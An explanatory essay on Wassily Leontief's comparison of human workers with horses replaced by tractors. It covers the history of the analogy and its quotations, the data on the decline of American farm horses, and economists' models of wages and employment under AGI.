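# Leontief's comparison of human workers with horses, and its use in debates about AGI

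## What Leontief said and how the comparison spread

People who compare human workers with horses argue that computers could take over people's jobs as engines took over the work of horses. Farmers, carriers and armies depended on horses for thousands of years. In the first half of the twentieth century, tractors, cars and trucks took over nearly all of that work, and most of the horses disappeared.

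Writers usually trace the comparison to Wassily Leontief (1906–1999), a Russian-American economist who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for developing input-output analysis, a way of tabulating what each industry buys from every other. In Econlib's example, an economist can use such a table to estimate how much more leather, labor and machinery shoemakers would need to raise production by 10 percent.

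Economists call any input to making goods and services a factor of production. Labor, machines and land are examples, as were horses on a farm in 1900. Technological unemployment is the loss of work to machines that do it more cheaply. John Maynard Keynes called it "a new disease" in 1930, as the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo recall in *The race between machines and humans* (2016). The comparison with horses now appears in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all, or nearly all, the mental work that people do, though Leontief had something more limited in mind.

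### Horses in Leontief's writing, 1979 to 1983

Leontief first used horses as an example of how a statistic can mislead. Economists measure labor productivity by dividing output by the number of workers or working hours. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) applied the same calculation to farming, in a case where the harvest stays constant while tractors replace horses. Suppose the harvest is 1,000 tons a year. With 100 horses, output per horse is 10 tons. When only 10 horses remain, it is 100 tons. The horses appear ten times as productive, while the tractors appear less productive every year because their number has grown. Yet farmers were giving up horses because tractors had become better value.

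Leontief used telephone operators as a human example. Calls per operator rise each time an automatic switchboard replaces an operator, and become infinite when the last one leaves. Output per worker can therefore rise while employers are learning to do without workers, even though people often take such a rise as good news for them.

In 1979, Leontief was worried that working hours had stopped falling. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. He regarded this as a benign, voluntary kind of technological unemployment, because workers took part of the labor saved by machines as leisure. But the week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, even though manufacturers had kept introducing new machines. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty men per shift. Leontief expected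 technological unemployment to become involuntary unless people, who unlike horses can vote, acted to prevent it.

In a September 1982 essay for Scientific American, "The Distribution of Work and Income", Leontief explained why he thought the new machines differed from the old ones. The economist Timothy Taylor reviewed the essay in 2016 on his blog Conversable Economist. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but the new ones took over "the functions of the human nervous system", starting with simple mental tasks and going on to harder ones, in offices as well as factories. Steam engines still needed people to guide them, and on Leontief's account the growing demand for that kind of work raised wages for two centuries. If machines do the thinking as well, displaced workers have no obvious better job to move up to. In *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*,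 Leontief (1983) added that the market had distributed income well only because nineteenth-century technology strengthened labor's place in production.

Leontief repeated the comparison in a short piece for the newsletter Bottom Line Personal, dated April 30, 1983, which Taylor also quotes. He wrote that a farmer could not stop tractors from replacing his horses by feeding them fewer oats, so the farmer got rid of the horses. That year Leontief also gave the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium on technology and employment, as Mabry and Sharplin (1986) mention in their early rebuttal, *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* Leontief's chapter for the symposium volume, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, is the fullest version of the argument.

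Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who does a job by following specific instructions. He concluded that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs on the farm. He also rejected the standard reassurance that a worker who loses a job in one industry will necessarily find one in another, which he thought was no more valid for workers than for horses.

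A more careful version of the oats argument compares two costs. Let *u* be the cost of keeping a horse alive and able to work, and let *m* be the cost of getting the same work from a tractor. The farmer keeps the horse as long as *u* is below *m*. Smaller rations lower *u*, so they can delay the switch to tractors, which is more than Leontief had allowed in the newsletter. But *u* cannot fall below the minimum cost of keeping a horse able to work, while *m* keeps falling as engineers improve the tractor. Once *m* is below that minimum, cutting rations can no longer make the horse cheaper than the tractor. Leontief assumed that machines would improve "without any limits", but the argument only requires that machine costs can fall below the minimum cost of upkeep. For people, the minimum is a wage they can live on, and Leontief thought there was little room to cut wages.

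The growth of service jobs did not reassure Leontief either. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on services and less on food and clothing. This shift creates jobs while machines eliminate them elsewhere, and employment figures show only the net effect. Leontief argued that the shift would have to slow once services made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, and that machines would then eliminate jobs faster than the shift created them. Near the end of the chapter, he made one exception for creative imagination, "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines", but he thought only a few outstanding people would be widely recognized for it.

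### The quotation and its variants

The best-known sentence of the chapter circulates in two wordings. In one, people's place as the chief factor of production "is bound to diminish", much as the part that horses played in farming "was first diminished and then eliminated" by tractors. In the other, man's role "will decrease" as the role of horses did, until tractors had replaced them all. The database For Work / Against Work lists this second version under Leontief (1983), page 3. The page number is plausible, because Leontief's chapter follows a two-page introduction on pages 1 and 2 of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The wording is more doubtful. "Is bound to diminish" appears in the chapter's text as reprinted by Fabius Maximus, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee also quote it in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015).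 The other version reads like a paraphrase, or a translation back into English, that somebody later took for the original.

Leontief's sentence also became broader when it was quoted. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cut the words about agriculture and tractors, and they left out the previous sentence, about workers who follow specific instructions. The second omission matters more because it turns a claim about a certain kind of job into a prediction about everybody.

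People now treat an even shorter form, "humans could go the way of horses", as Leontief's own words. Edwards (2026), in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, an article for Fortune, says in a footnote that it is the long sentence shortened over the years. That is probably right for the exact wording, but Leontief seems to have said something very close. Alexander (1983), in *The New Economy*, TIME's May 30 cover story, quotes him directly: "Human workers will go the way of the horse." If Alexander quoted him accurately, the blunt version is as old as the careful one, and it had "will" where the modern paraphrase has "could".

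Some writers date the comparison much earlier. In 2016 Acemoglu and Restrepo illustrated it with a remark that labor would become "less and less important", which they attributed to "Machines and Man", an article Leontief published in 1952. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) credited the same remark to a New York Times interview of February 8, 1983, so the earlier date looks like a slip. It was an easy slip to make because Leontief did write about automation in 1952, and the contents list of Scientific American (1952) introduces his article with the question whether automatic control will "cause widespread technological unemployment". *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 forum post on what horses imply for AGI, dates the comparison to 1966 but gives no reference. On this evidence, the comparison goes back to 1979.

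### The forecast and the record

Leontief published his warning when high unemployment made it easy to believe. The US rate rose above 10 percent in September 1982, the month of his Scientific American essay, and stayed there until June 1983. He saw a "chronic increase" behind the figure, with each business cycle leaving more people out of work than the one before. That increase stopped, and Taylor counts several later periods with a rate of 5.5 percent or less, among them the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s, and the months from February 2015 to the time of his review. According to the 2025 post on horse employment history, unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 high, except for a brief spike during the pandemic in spring 2020. John Diebold, the consultant whose 1952 book made "automation" a familiar word, was right about unemployment when he told TIME in 1983 that such warnings tend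 to come at the bottom of a recession and that people forget them a couple of years later.

Leontief's predictions about income were more accurate. He expected the labor share, the fraction of total income paid to workers, to start falling under the same competitive forces that had once raised it, and Acemoglu and Restrepo cite studies that found a decline in the United States in recent decades. Median real wages have not fallen as he feared, but according to the forum post they are barely above their 1979 level. Taylor thinks the essay was wrong about joblessness and right about inequality. He says it left out that technology also produces new goods that people want and pay for, and whole industries to make them.

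Forty years without mass unemployment are strong evidence against Leontief's timing but weaker evidence against his mechanism, because the computers of those years were partial substitutes, taking over some of a worker's tasks and leaving others. Economists who forecast modest effects from AI generally assume that it will also be a partial substitute. Edwards reports that Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate 25 percent of working hours and displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs while companies adopt it, adding about 0.6 percentage points to unemployment at the peak. Because this estimate leaves three quarters of working hours to people, we can't learn much from it about AGI. The New York Times column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) had already reported that, although most economists still rejected Leontief's analogy, the consensus was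 "starting to fray".

### Grey's video

By then a YouTube video had brought the comparison to a much larger audience. CGP Grey, a pseudonymous blogger and podcaster who makes explanatory films, released the fifteen-minute *Humans Need Not Apply* on August 13, 2014. It had 1.5 million views by that Sunday, according to Fortune's *Bots already run the N.Y. Stock Exchange* (2014). Grey later retitled it *What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us*. He makes much the same argument as Leontief but does not name him in the narration.

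Grey imagines two horses talking in the early 1900s. One worries that the new "mechanical muscles" will make horses unnecessary. The other cheerfully replies that technology has so far taken over their worst jobs, that city work is comfortable, and that even if the car catches on, there will be new jobs for horses that they can't yet imagine. Grey's point is that people reason about their own future as the cheerful horse does, from good past experience, and that the horse's experience was real. In 2021 a reader of the forum Hacker News used the passage to answer the claim in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that people always discover new jobs after a technological revolution. HN Theater, a site that collects such comments, preserves the reply.

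As Vice's *Why automation today is like computers in the 1980s* recounts, Grey moves from muscles to "mechanical minds", a step Leontief had taken in 1982. A post on Jason Kottke's blog, *Humans need not apply*, reduces the reasoning to two premises: technology gets better, cheaper and faster at a rate biology cannot match, and economics always wins. Grey concludes that many capable people will become unemployable "through no fault of their own", in the narration that Roggeveen transcribed for the Lowy Institute in *Humans need not apply*. Grey says horses did not get lazy, but little of the work they can do pays for their housing and hay. On this view, workers can be as diligent and skilled as ever and still lose out because the alternative has become cheaper.

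Grey also dropped Leontief's exception for creative work. His examples include machines that compose and paint, as Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* shows. He ends by urging viewers to start thinking about what to do, but doesn't propose a remedy.

Grey also used the example of self-driving cars, which he presented in 2014 as already working. Two years later, *Jobs threatened by machines* still described them as "just a few regulations away" from city streets. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, but people still do most paid driving. The change has gone in the direction Grey described, but much more slowly than his tone suggested.

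### From automation to AGI

The comparison with horses entered the literature on AGI in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* to show that technology can either complement workers or substitute for them. Carriages and ploughs complemented horses and made them more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the horse population collapsed. Bostrom argued that AI could likewise go from complementing human workers to replacing them. If anyone can copy a digital worker cheaply, market wages fall, possibly below what a person needs to live.

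Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar position by reasoning from the progress of AI. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if progress continues it can only be a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything". According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei thinks AI replaces human labor in general, where earlier machines replaced particular jobs, and can also do the kind of mental work that new jobs would normally involve. That would make AI a general substitute, taking over nearly all of a worker's tasks as the combustion engine did for horses. Leontief limited his comparison to workers who follow specific instructions and treated creative imagination separately, but Amodei's forecast covers both.

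People now use the horse comparison to support three different claims, which need different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that past job growth does not guarantee future jobs. One clear case is enough to support this claim, and horses are such a case, since demand for their work survived a long run of inventions before it failed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment if AGI arrives. This is a fair reply to economists such as Mabry and Sharplin, who argued that unlimited human wants make long-run involuntary unemployment impossible in a free economy. The conclusion does not establish how likely permanent mass unemployment is.

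A bolder claim is that replacement can come suddenly, after a long period without apparent trouble. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make this claim when they ask whether human labor faces a "tipping point" like the one horses reached around 1900, after their numbers had grown rapidly for six decades. The AI researcher Andy Jones has applied the same pattern to his own field. Whether the history of horses supports the claim depends on how fast engines displaced them and what delayed the engines. By Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own figures, the decline took about half a century, so it was sudden only on a long timescale.

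The most serious claim is that wages can fall below the cost of living. Leontief makes this point with the oats, and Bostrom makes it with digital workers who cost little to copy. For this to happen, a person's work must lose value faster than food, housing and other necessities become cheaper. AI could lower both the value of work and the price of necessities, so the fact that horses lost their jobs doesn't prove that people's wages will fall below the cost of living.

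## How engines replaced horses

For most of the nineteenth century, better transport meant more work for horses. Canal building had taken off in England around 1750. A horse towing a canal boat can move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected carriers to need far fewer horses. But cheap carriage encouraged people to send more goods, and the country kept at least as many horses as before.

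Railways were a more serious rival because a locomotive needs no horse. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 the railway had reduced them to one. But railways replaced horses only on long journeys. Horses still had to carry passengers and freight to and from stations, and these short trips multiplied as rail traffic grew. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated in *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* (1976) that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

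The combustion engine also began as a partial substitute. It became a general one only after some thirty years of improvements.

### Counting the horses

Published figures for the American peak run from 21 to 27 million, because writers count different animals in different years. The most consistent long series comes from the Census of Agriculture, compiled in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. It counts horses and mules on farms in the 48 contiguous states, including colts and a small number of donkeys. The total rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 21.5 million in 1900. The table gives later totals, alongside estimates from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

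| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change since previous row | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | | |
| 1910 | 24.0 | +12% | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% | 97% (1960) |

The other published peaks are compatible with this series. Olmstead and Rhode use yearly estimates from the Department of Agriculture, which peak at 26.7 million in 1918, between two censuses. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) gives more than 21 million horses and 5 million mules for the 1910s, so a peak of 21 million may refer to horses alone. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figure of 21 million includes mules, but it is for 1900, when numbers were still rising. Numbers began to fall almost two decades later than their account suggests.

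The census series leaves out horses in towns and mines. According to Olmstead and Rhode, there were 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. That is a fall of 89 percent in fifteen years, while a similar decline on farms took about four decades.

### Why farms took so long

The first gasoline tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Steckel and White report that American farmers were using only about 1,000 of them in 1910. They could plow, harrow and power a thresher by belt, but they could not pass between rows of growing corn to weed, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses.

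International Harvester's Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor able to work among growing row crops. It was also among the first with a power takeoff, a shaft that lets the tractor's engine drive a towed machine. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling as well. General-purpose models accounted for 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

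Many farmers still kept horses or mules. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 18.6 percent had both, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor and no animals. Tractors already supplied almost two thirds of the pulling power, but somebody who looked only at the ownership figures could have concluded that the tractor was still a supplement to the horse.

Falling prices slowed the replacement of horses. In 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland. As their numbers fell, farmers could use that land for other crops, and feed became cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode plot a series in which the price of hay, adjusted for inflation, fell by about half between 1910 and 1930. A grown horse also cost less than half as much in real terms in 1925 as in 1915. Horse prices had halved in the five years to 1925 even in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi,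 where barely 1 percent of farms had a tractor, because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Tractor dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to reduce the local supply.

Breeders reacted much faster than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode calculate the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When the ratio is below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. They estimate that a permanent 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, the number of licensed studs in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the horse population.

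By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new power capacity on farms in most years, a quarter of a century before most farms had a tractor. Farmers sent few of their existing animals to slaughter, so most worked into old age, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports that about two thirds of the farms still using work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

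### The cost of the people who worked with horses

Horses need people to drive and look after them, so the cost of horse power depends on wages. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, built a model to find out how much this mattered. In the model, a farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land each year and can change it without delay. Using actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the model closely matched the spread of tractors. They conclude that, contrary to what many historians had thought, farmers were not slow to adopt the tractor.

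Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that horse work and tractor work are close substitutes. If horse work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to tractor work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 5.5 percent. In their model, tractors also replace labor more easily than horses do, so higher wages favor tractors. Real farm wages barely changed from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. They regard wages as more important than improvements in tractors, although holding tractor quality at its 1910 level also made the model predict far too few tractors in every decade.

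Holding the price of horses at its 1910 level made hardly any difference to tractor adoption, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. This seems to contradict Olmstead and Rhode, who think cheaper horses delayed the tractor, but the test changed only the price of the animals, so cheaper feed could still have caused some of the delay.

Wages are a weak point in the comparison with people. Horses lost their work partly because human labor became more expensive, but AGI might make it cheaper. Employers might then lack that reason to switch to machines, and whether they replaced workers would depend more on how far the cost of the machines falls.

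### Jones on steady progress and sudden replacement

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, argues that engines improved steadily but replaced horses suddenly. In *Horses*, an essay he published on his website in December 2025, he finds the same pattern in chess and in his own job, part of which was answering colleagues' questions. Within six months, 80 percent of the questions they used to bring him went to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

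Chess ratings help explain how steady progress can have a sudden effect. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 points out of 11. Suppose a program starts 400 points below a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year. After eight years they are equal, and after sixteen the program can expect about 10 points out of 11. Its rating rises at the same rate throughout, but it goes from usually losing matches to usually winning them in the few years around the point where they are equal.

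Jones's figure for horses is wrong, however. He writes that 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. In the census series, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60 percent in those years, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. It fell by nearly 90 percent over a longer period, from 1920 to 1959. The decline was steady, at roughly 5 or 6 million animals per decade.

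His general point is better supported than the figure. Horses did disappear quickly from towns, and breeders cut back long before most farmers gave up their animals. If workers followed the same pattern, the first signs would appear in hiring and training, and total employment could hold up for years afterward. Jones's own experience is weaker evidence because it concerns one task in one job, at the company that makes Claude. It resembles railways taking over long-distance haulage more than tractors replacing horses on farms.

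### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does. Even a producer who is worse at everything will normally have a comparative advantage in something. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it nonsensical to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in all activities, and expected that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

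The economist Brad DeLong replied the same year by applying their sentence to horses. He wrote in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that one could just as easily have said a century earlier that most horses would still have useful tasks to perform. Demand for their labor collapsed anyway, because an additional horse "was not worth its feed and care".

An invented example shows how both statements about horses can be true. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul only 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing.

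Suppose farmers can hire as many tractors as they like at *r* dollars a day, and a horse's upkeep is $1.50 a day. A day's plowing by the horse saves one fifth of a tractor-day, so it is worth at most *r*/5. A day's hauling saves only one tenth of a tractor-day. When *r* is $10, the horse's plowing is worth up to $2.00 a day, and the farmer keeps the horse. When *r* falls to $5, the plowing is worth at most $1.00, and the farmer gives the horse up. The horse has the same comparative advantage in plowing at both prices. Comparative advantage determines which job the farmer should give the horse if he keeps it, but not whether that job will pay for its upkeep.

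More generally, if a horse does *h* units of a task in a day and a tractor does *t*, the horse's day is worth at most *r* × *h*/*t*, for the task where *h*/*t* is highest. This limit depends on a ready supply of tractors. If tractors were scarce, their owners would use them where they were most valuable, *r* would stay high, and farmers would still need horses for the plowing. But factories kept building more. Ford cut the price of its small tractor from $625 to $395 in January 1922, and the number of tractors on American farms rose from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million in 1960.

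The example keeps upkeep fixed, but tractors also made feed cheaper. Suppose feed is half of the $1.50. If its price halves, upkeep falls to about $1.13, and the horse is worth keeping until *r* drops below about $5.63. Even if feed were free, the remaining 75 cents would make the horse too expensive once *r* fell below $3.75. Those 75 cents pay for stabling, veterinary care and, above all, people's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that, because of the tractor, farmers spent 760 million fewer hours caring for work animals in 1944 than around 1920.

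DeLong's reply therefore successfully answers the argument from comparative advantage, but Mokyr and his coauthors had other reasons for optimism. They expected necessities to become much cheaper, and they accepted that some workers might need their wages topped up. Both points could hold even if some workers couldn't earn a living from the work that remains.

### The argument in premises

The history of horses supports an argument with four premises, which can apply to any kind of worker:

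1. A general substitute appears, able to do nearly all of the worker's tasks.
2. Producers can expand the supply of the substitute at falling cost.
3. The value of the worker's labor falls below the cost of the worker's upkeep.
4. No new work appears that only the worker can do.

If all four conditions hold, it no longer pays to keep the worker for the work. Railways did not meet the first condition, and tractors met it on most farms only in the early 1940s. Under the second, *r* keeps falling, and under the third, it falls far enough. The fourth is necessary because a machine that cannot do a task does not limit what the worker can earn by doing that task. The fourth condition did not entirely hold even for horses. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines at the start of 1999, and their owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

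## Whether people would keep paid work where horses did not

Economists who expect people to fare better than horses usually think either that there will be new work only people can do or that AI will replace people less completely than engines replaced horses. The new work would go to people because the tasks are too new for machines or because customers want a person to do them.

### New tasks

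Acemoglu and Restrepo answered Leontief directly in 2018, arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. When a truck replaced a horse, for example, the horse's driver could become a mechanic.

In their model, production requires a fixed number of tasks, ordered from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. Suppose there are 100, and machines do tasks 1 to 40 while people do the other 60. Engineers then automate tasks 41 to 45, which leaves people with 55 tasks. If inventors also create tasks 101 to 105 that replace tasks 1 to 5, people again do 60 tasks and machines 40. Automation alone reduces employment and labor's share of income, and it may reduce wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects.

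Prices can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, so firms gain less from automating another task and more from creating new ones for people. Consistent with this, the Goldman Sachs report that Edwards covered found that only 40 percent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago.

But even in the model, the balance fails if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, because firms then end up automating every task. The model also assumes that people are better than machines at a task while it is new. This was true when the machines were looms and switchboards, because an engineer had to design a machine for each task. New tasks would keep appearing with AGI, but it could do most of the mental ones as soon as somebody thought of them, so people would have no advantage in those.

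### Wages when AI can do every task

In *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing capacity (compute), and that compute keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, an employer has no reason to pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job.

If a unit of compute produces goods worth $2 an hour, and an AI system needs ten units to match a bookkeeper, the bookkeeper can earn up to $20 an hour. Tractors limited the value of a horse's work in the same way, but they kept getting cheaper until the horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute eventually stops falling. Once AI can do all the essential work, doubling the compute roughly doubles the output, so an additional unit remains as useful as before.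 The bookkeeper therefore still earns $20 an hour, however large the economy becomes.

Even if wages stay the same, labor's share of total income falls toward zero as compute grows. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human workers, and the economy has 900. Workers then receive 100/1,000 of total income, or 10 percent. When the economy has 9,900 units, the same wages make up 1 percent.

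Restrepo expects people to keep some jobs. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food and logistics as examples. He expects AI to eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Hospitality, crafts and other work that growth does not depend on may remain entirely human. But employers leave this work to people only because their wages are lower than the cost of the compute that would replace them, so pay in these jobs doesn't rise.

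How workers get to this point depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can. A worker's pay can then rise while there is still one task AI cannot do, and drop suddenly when AI can do that task too. This is a better reason to expect sudden losses than the comparison with farm horses, whose decline was gradual.

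Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that some workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would be worth more there than in the AGI economy, moving them would increase total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. The result applies to workers as a group, so people with particular skills could still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy were scarce too, a zone without AI would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but thinks its effect would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy.

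### Wages when other inputs are scarce

For Matthew Barnett, a researcher who analyzed the question for the research group Epoch AI, these other inputs are the main problem. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for total output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. Barnett treats AGI as an addition to the labor supply, so *L* = *H* + *M*, where *H* is the number of human workers and *M* is the number of workers that AI could replace. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *a* × *A* × *K*^*b* / *L*^(1−*a*).

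With the common textbook values *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, if AI makes the labor supply ten times as large and capital stays the same, the wage is divided by the cube root of 10 and falls to about 46 percent of its old level. Total output rises more than fourfold, but most of the gain goes to the owners of AI and capital. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level. Better technology could also restore the wage with capital fixed, but *A* would have to rise by a factor of about 2.2.

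In this version, wages fall only if AI workers multiply much faster than the things they need to work with. Barnett thinks that could happen for a while, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network that fast. But AGI would also speed up construction and research, and he thinks wages could well rise for many years.

Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because investment cannot create more land. With exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage falls to 79 percent of its old level if labor and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, and to 50 percent if they grow a thousandfold. Technology can offset the fall only while it keeps improving, and he argues that progress must eventually slow down. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about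 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI worker, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett estimates, by judgment rather than calculation, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

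Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek explain in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* why models' predictions about wages differ so much. Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share of it. With full automation, output would grow very fast while labor's share collapsed, so total wages could rise or fall.

### Imperfect substitution and supervision

Barnett's *H* + *M* treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, meaning that it replaces them at the same rate in every task. This is a stricter condition than being better at every task. An AI system that can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists is better at both jobs, but it is not a perfect substitute. In that case, people who work as economists free AI for programming, where its advantage is largest, and each of them adds more to production as the amount of AI grows.

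Engines were closer to perfect substitutes for horses than AI is likely to be for workers. Manuelli and Seshadri's measure of how easily tractors replaced horses was about 5.5, and it would be infinite for perfect substitutes. Economists usually estimate the same measure at 2 or less for workers with and without a college degree. If people with different schooling are such poor substitutes for each other, it would be surprising if AI were a perfect substitute for both groups.

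However, an imperfect substitute can still make a worker uneconomic to employ. The farmer in the plowing example gave up the horse even though the tractor was not a perfect substitute. Because their abilities are uneven, people will have some job they are relatively best at, but it may not pay a living wage. People could also produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they produce falls faster than their output rises.

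How quickly the supply of AI can grow matters more than how evenly its advantage over people is spread across jobs. It takes about two decades to raise and train a worker, but an AI company can copy a trained model in minutes if it has the hardware. As long as AI is even slightly cheaper than people at the job they do best, its owners can keep adding copies.

Another advantage people have over horses is that they can operate new machines. Food is much cheaper than it was in 1900, yet farmers can still earn a living because a tractor lets one person work far more land. AI may lead to many inventions that raise people's output in the same way, but only if the new machines need a person to operate them.

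In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano answers the horse comparison by arguing that what people earn depends on whether AI can work without supervision and whether there is more compute than useful work for it. If every job still needs a person to exercise judgment or take responsibility, abundant compute is good for workers. Human time becomes the scarce input and all the income goes to labor, although the pay gap between experts and everybody else narrows. If AI can work alone and there is more compute than work, compute costs nothing to rent and everybody who knows less than the AI loses their job.

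Garicano's example is radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Real cases vary more than test images, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes, so hospitals kept a person on every case.

According to Garicano, AI that needs no supervision would not by itself put people in the position of horses. For that to happen, it must also be expensive to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, which involves specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, firms keep preparing more until all the compute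 is in use. Compute then rents for 50 cents per problem, and people can earn money by saving it. If preparation costs 90 cents, firms stop preparing problems and leave the remaining compute unused.

Garicano's argument corrects the idea that intelligence alone decides whether people keep paid work. But it shows only that wages stay above zero, and horses' work was also worth something when farmers gave them up. People could support themselves through work only if the compute they saved were worth more than their upkeep.

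### Services that customers want from a person

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the strongest reason human labor would not soon disappear was that people want to deal with other people. They argued that an unlimited desire for goods does not guarantee jobs, since even unlimited demand for transport would have done little for horses. But some wants involve a person directly. Spectators go to a match to see what human players can do, and a coach motivates people in a way an exercise book does not.

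Brynjolfsson and McAfee also forecast in 2015 that machines were unlikely to take over from human labor within a decade, and they were right. One reason they gave was that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and restaurants still hire people to do it. Another was that people had much better common sense and were better at finding useful new ideas in most fields, but that advantage is now much smaller. The case for lasting human work therefore depends more than it did in 2015 on what customers want.

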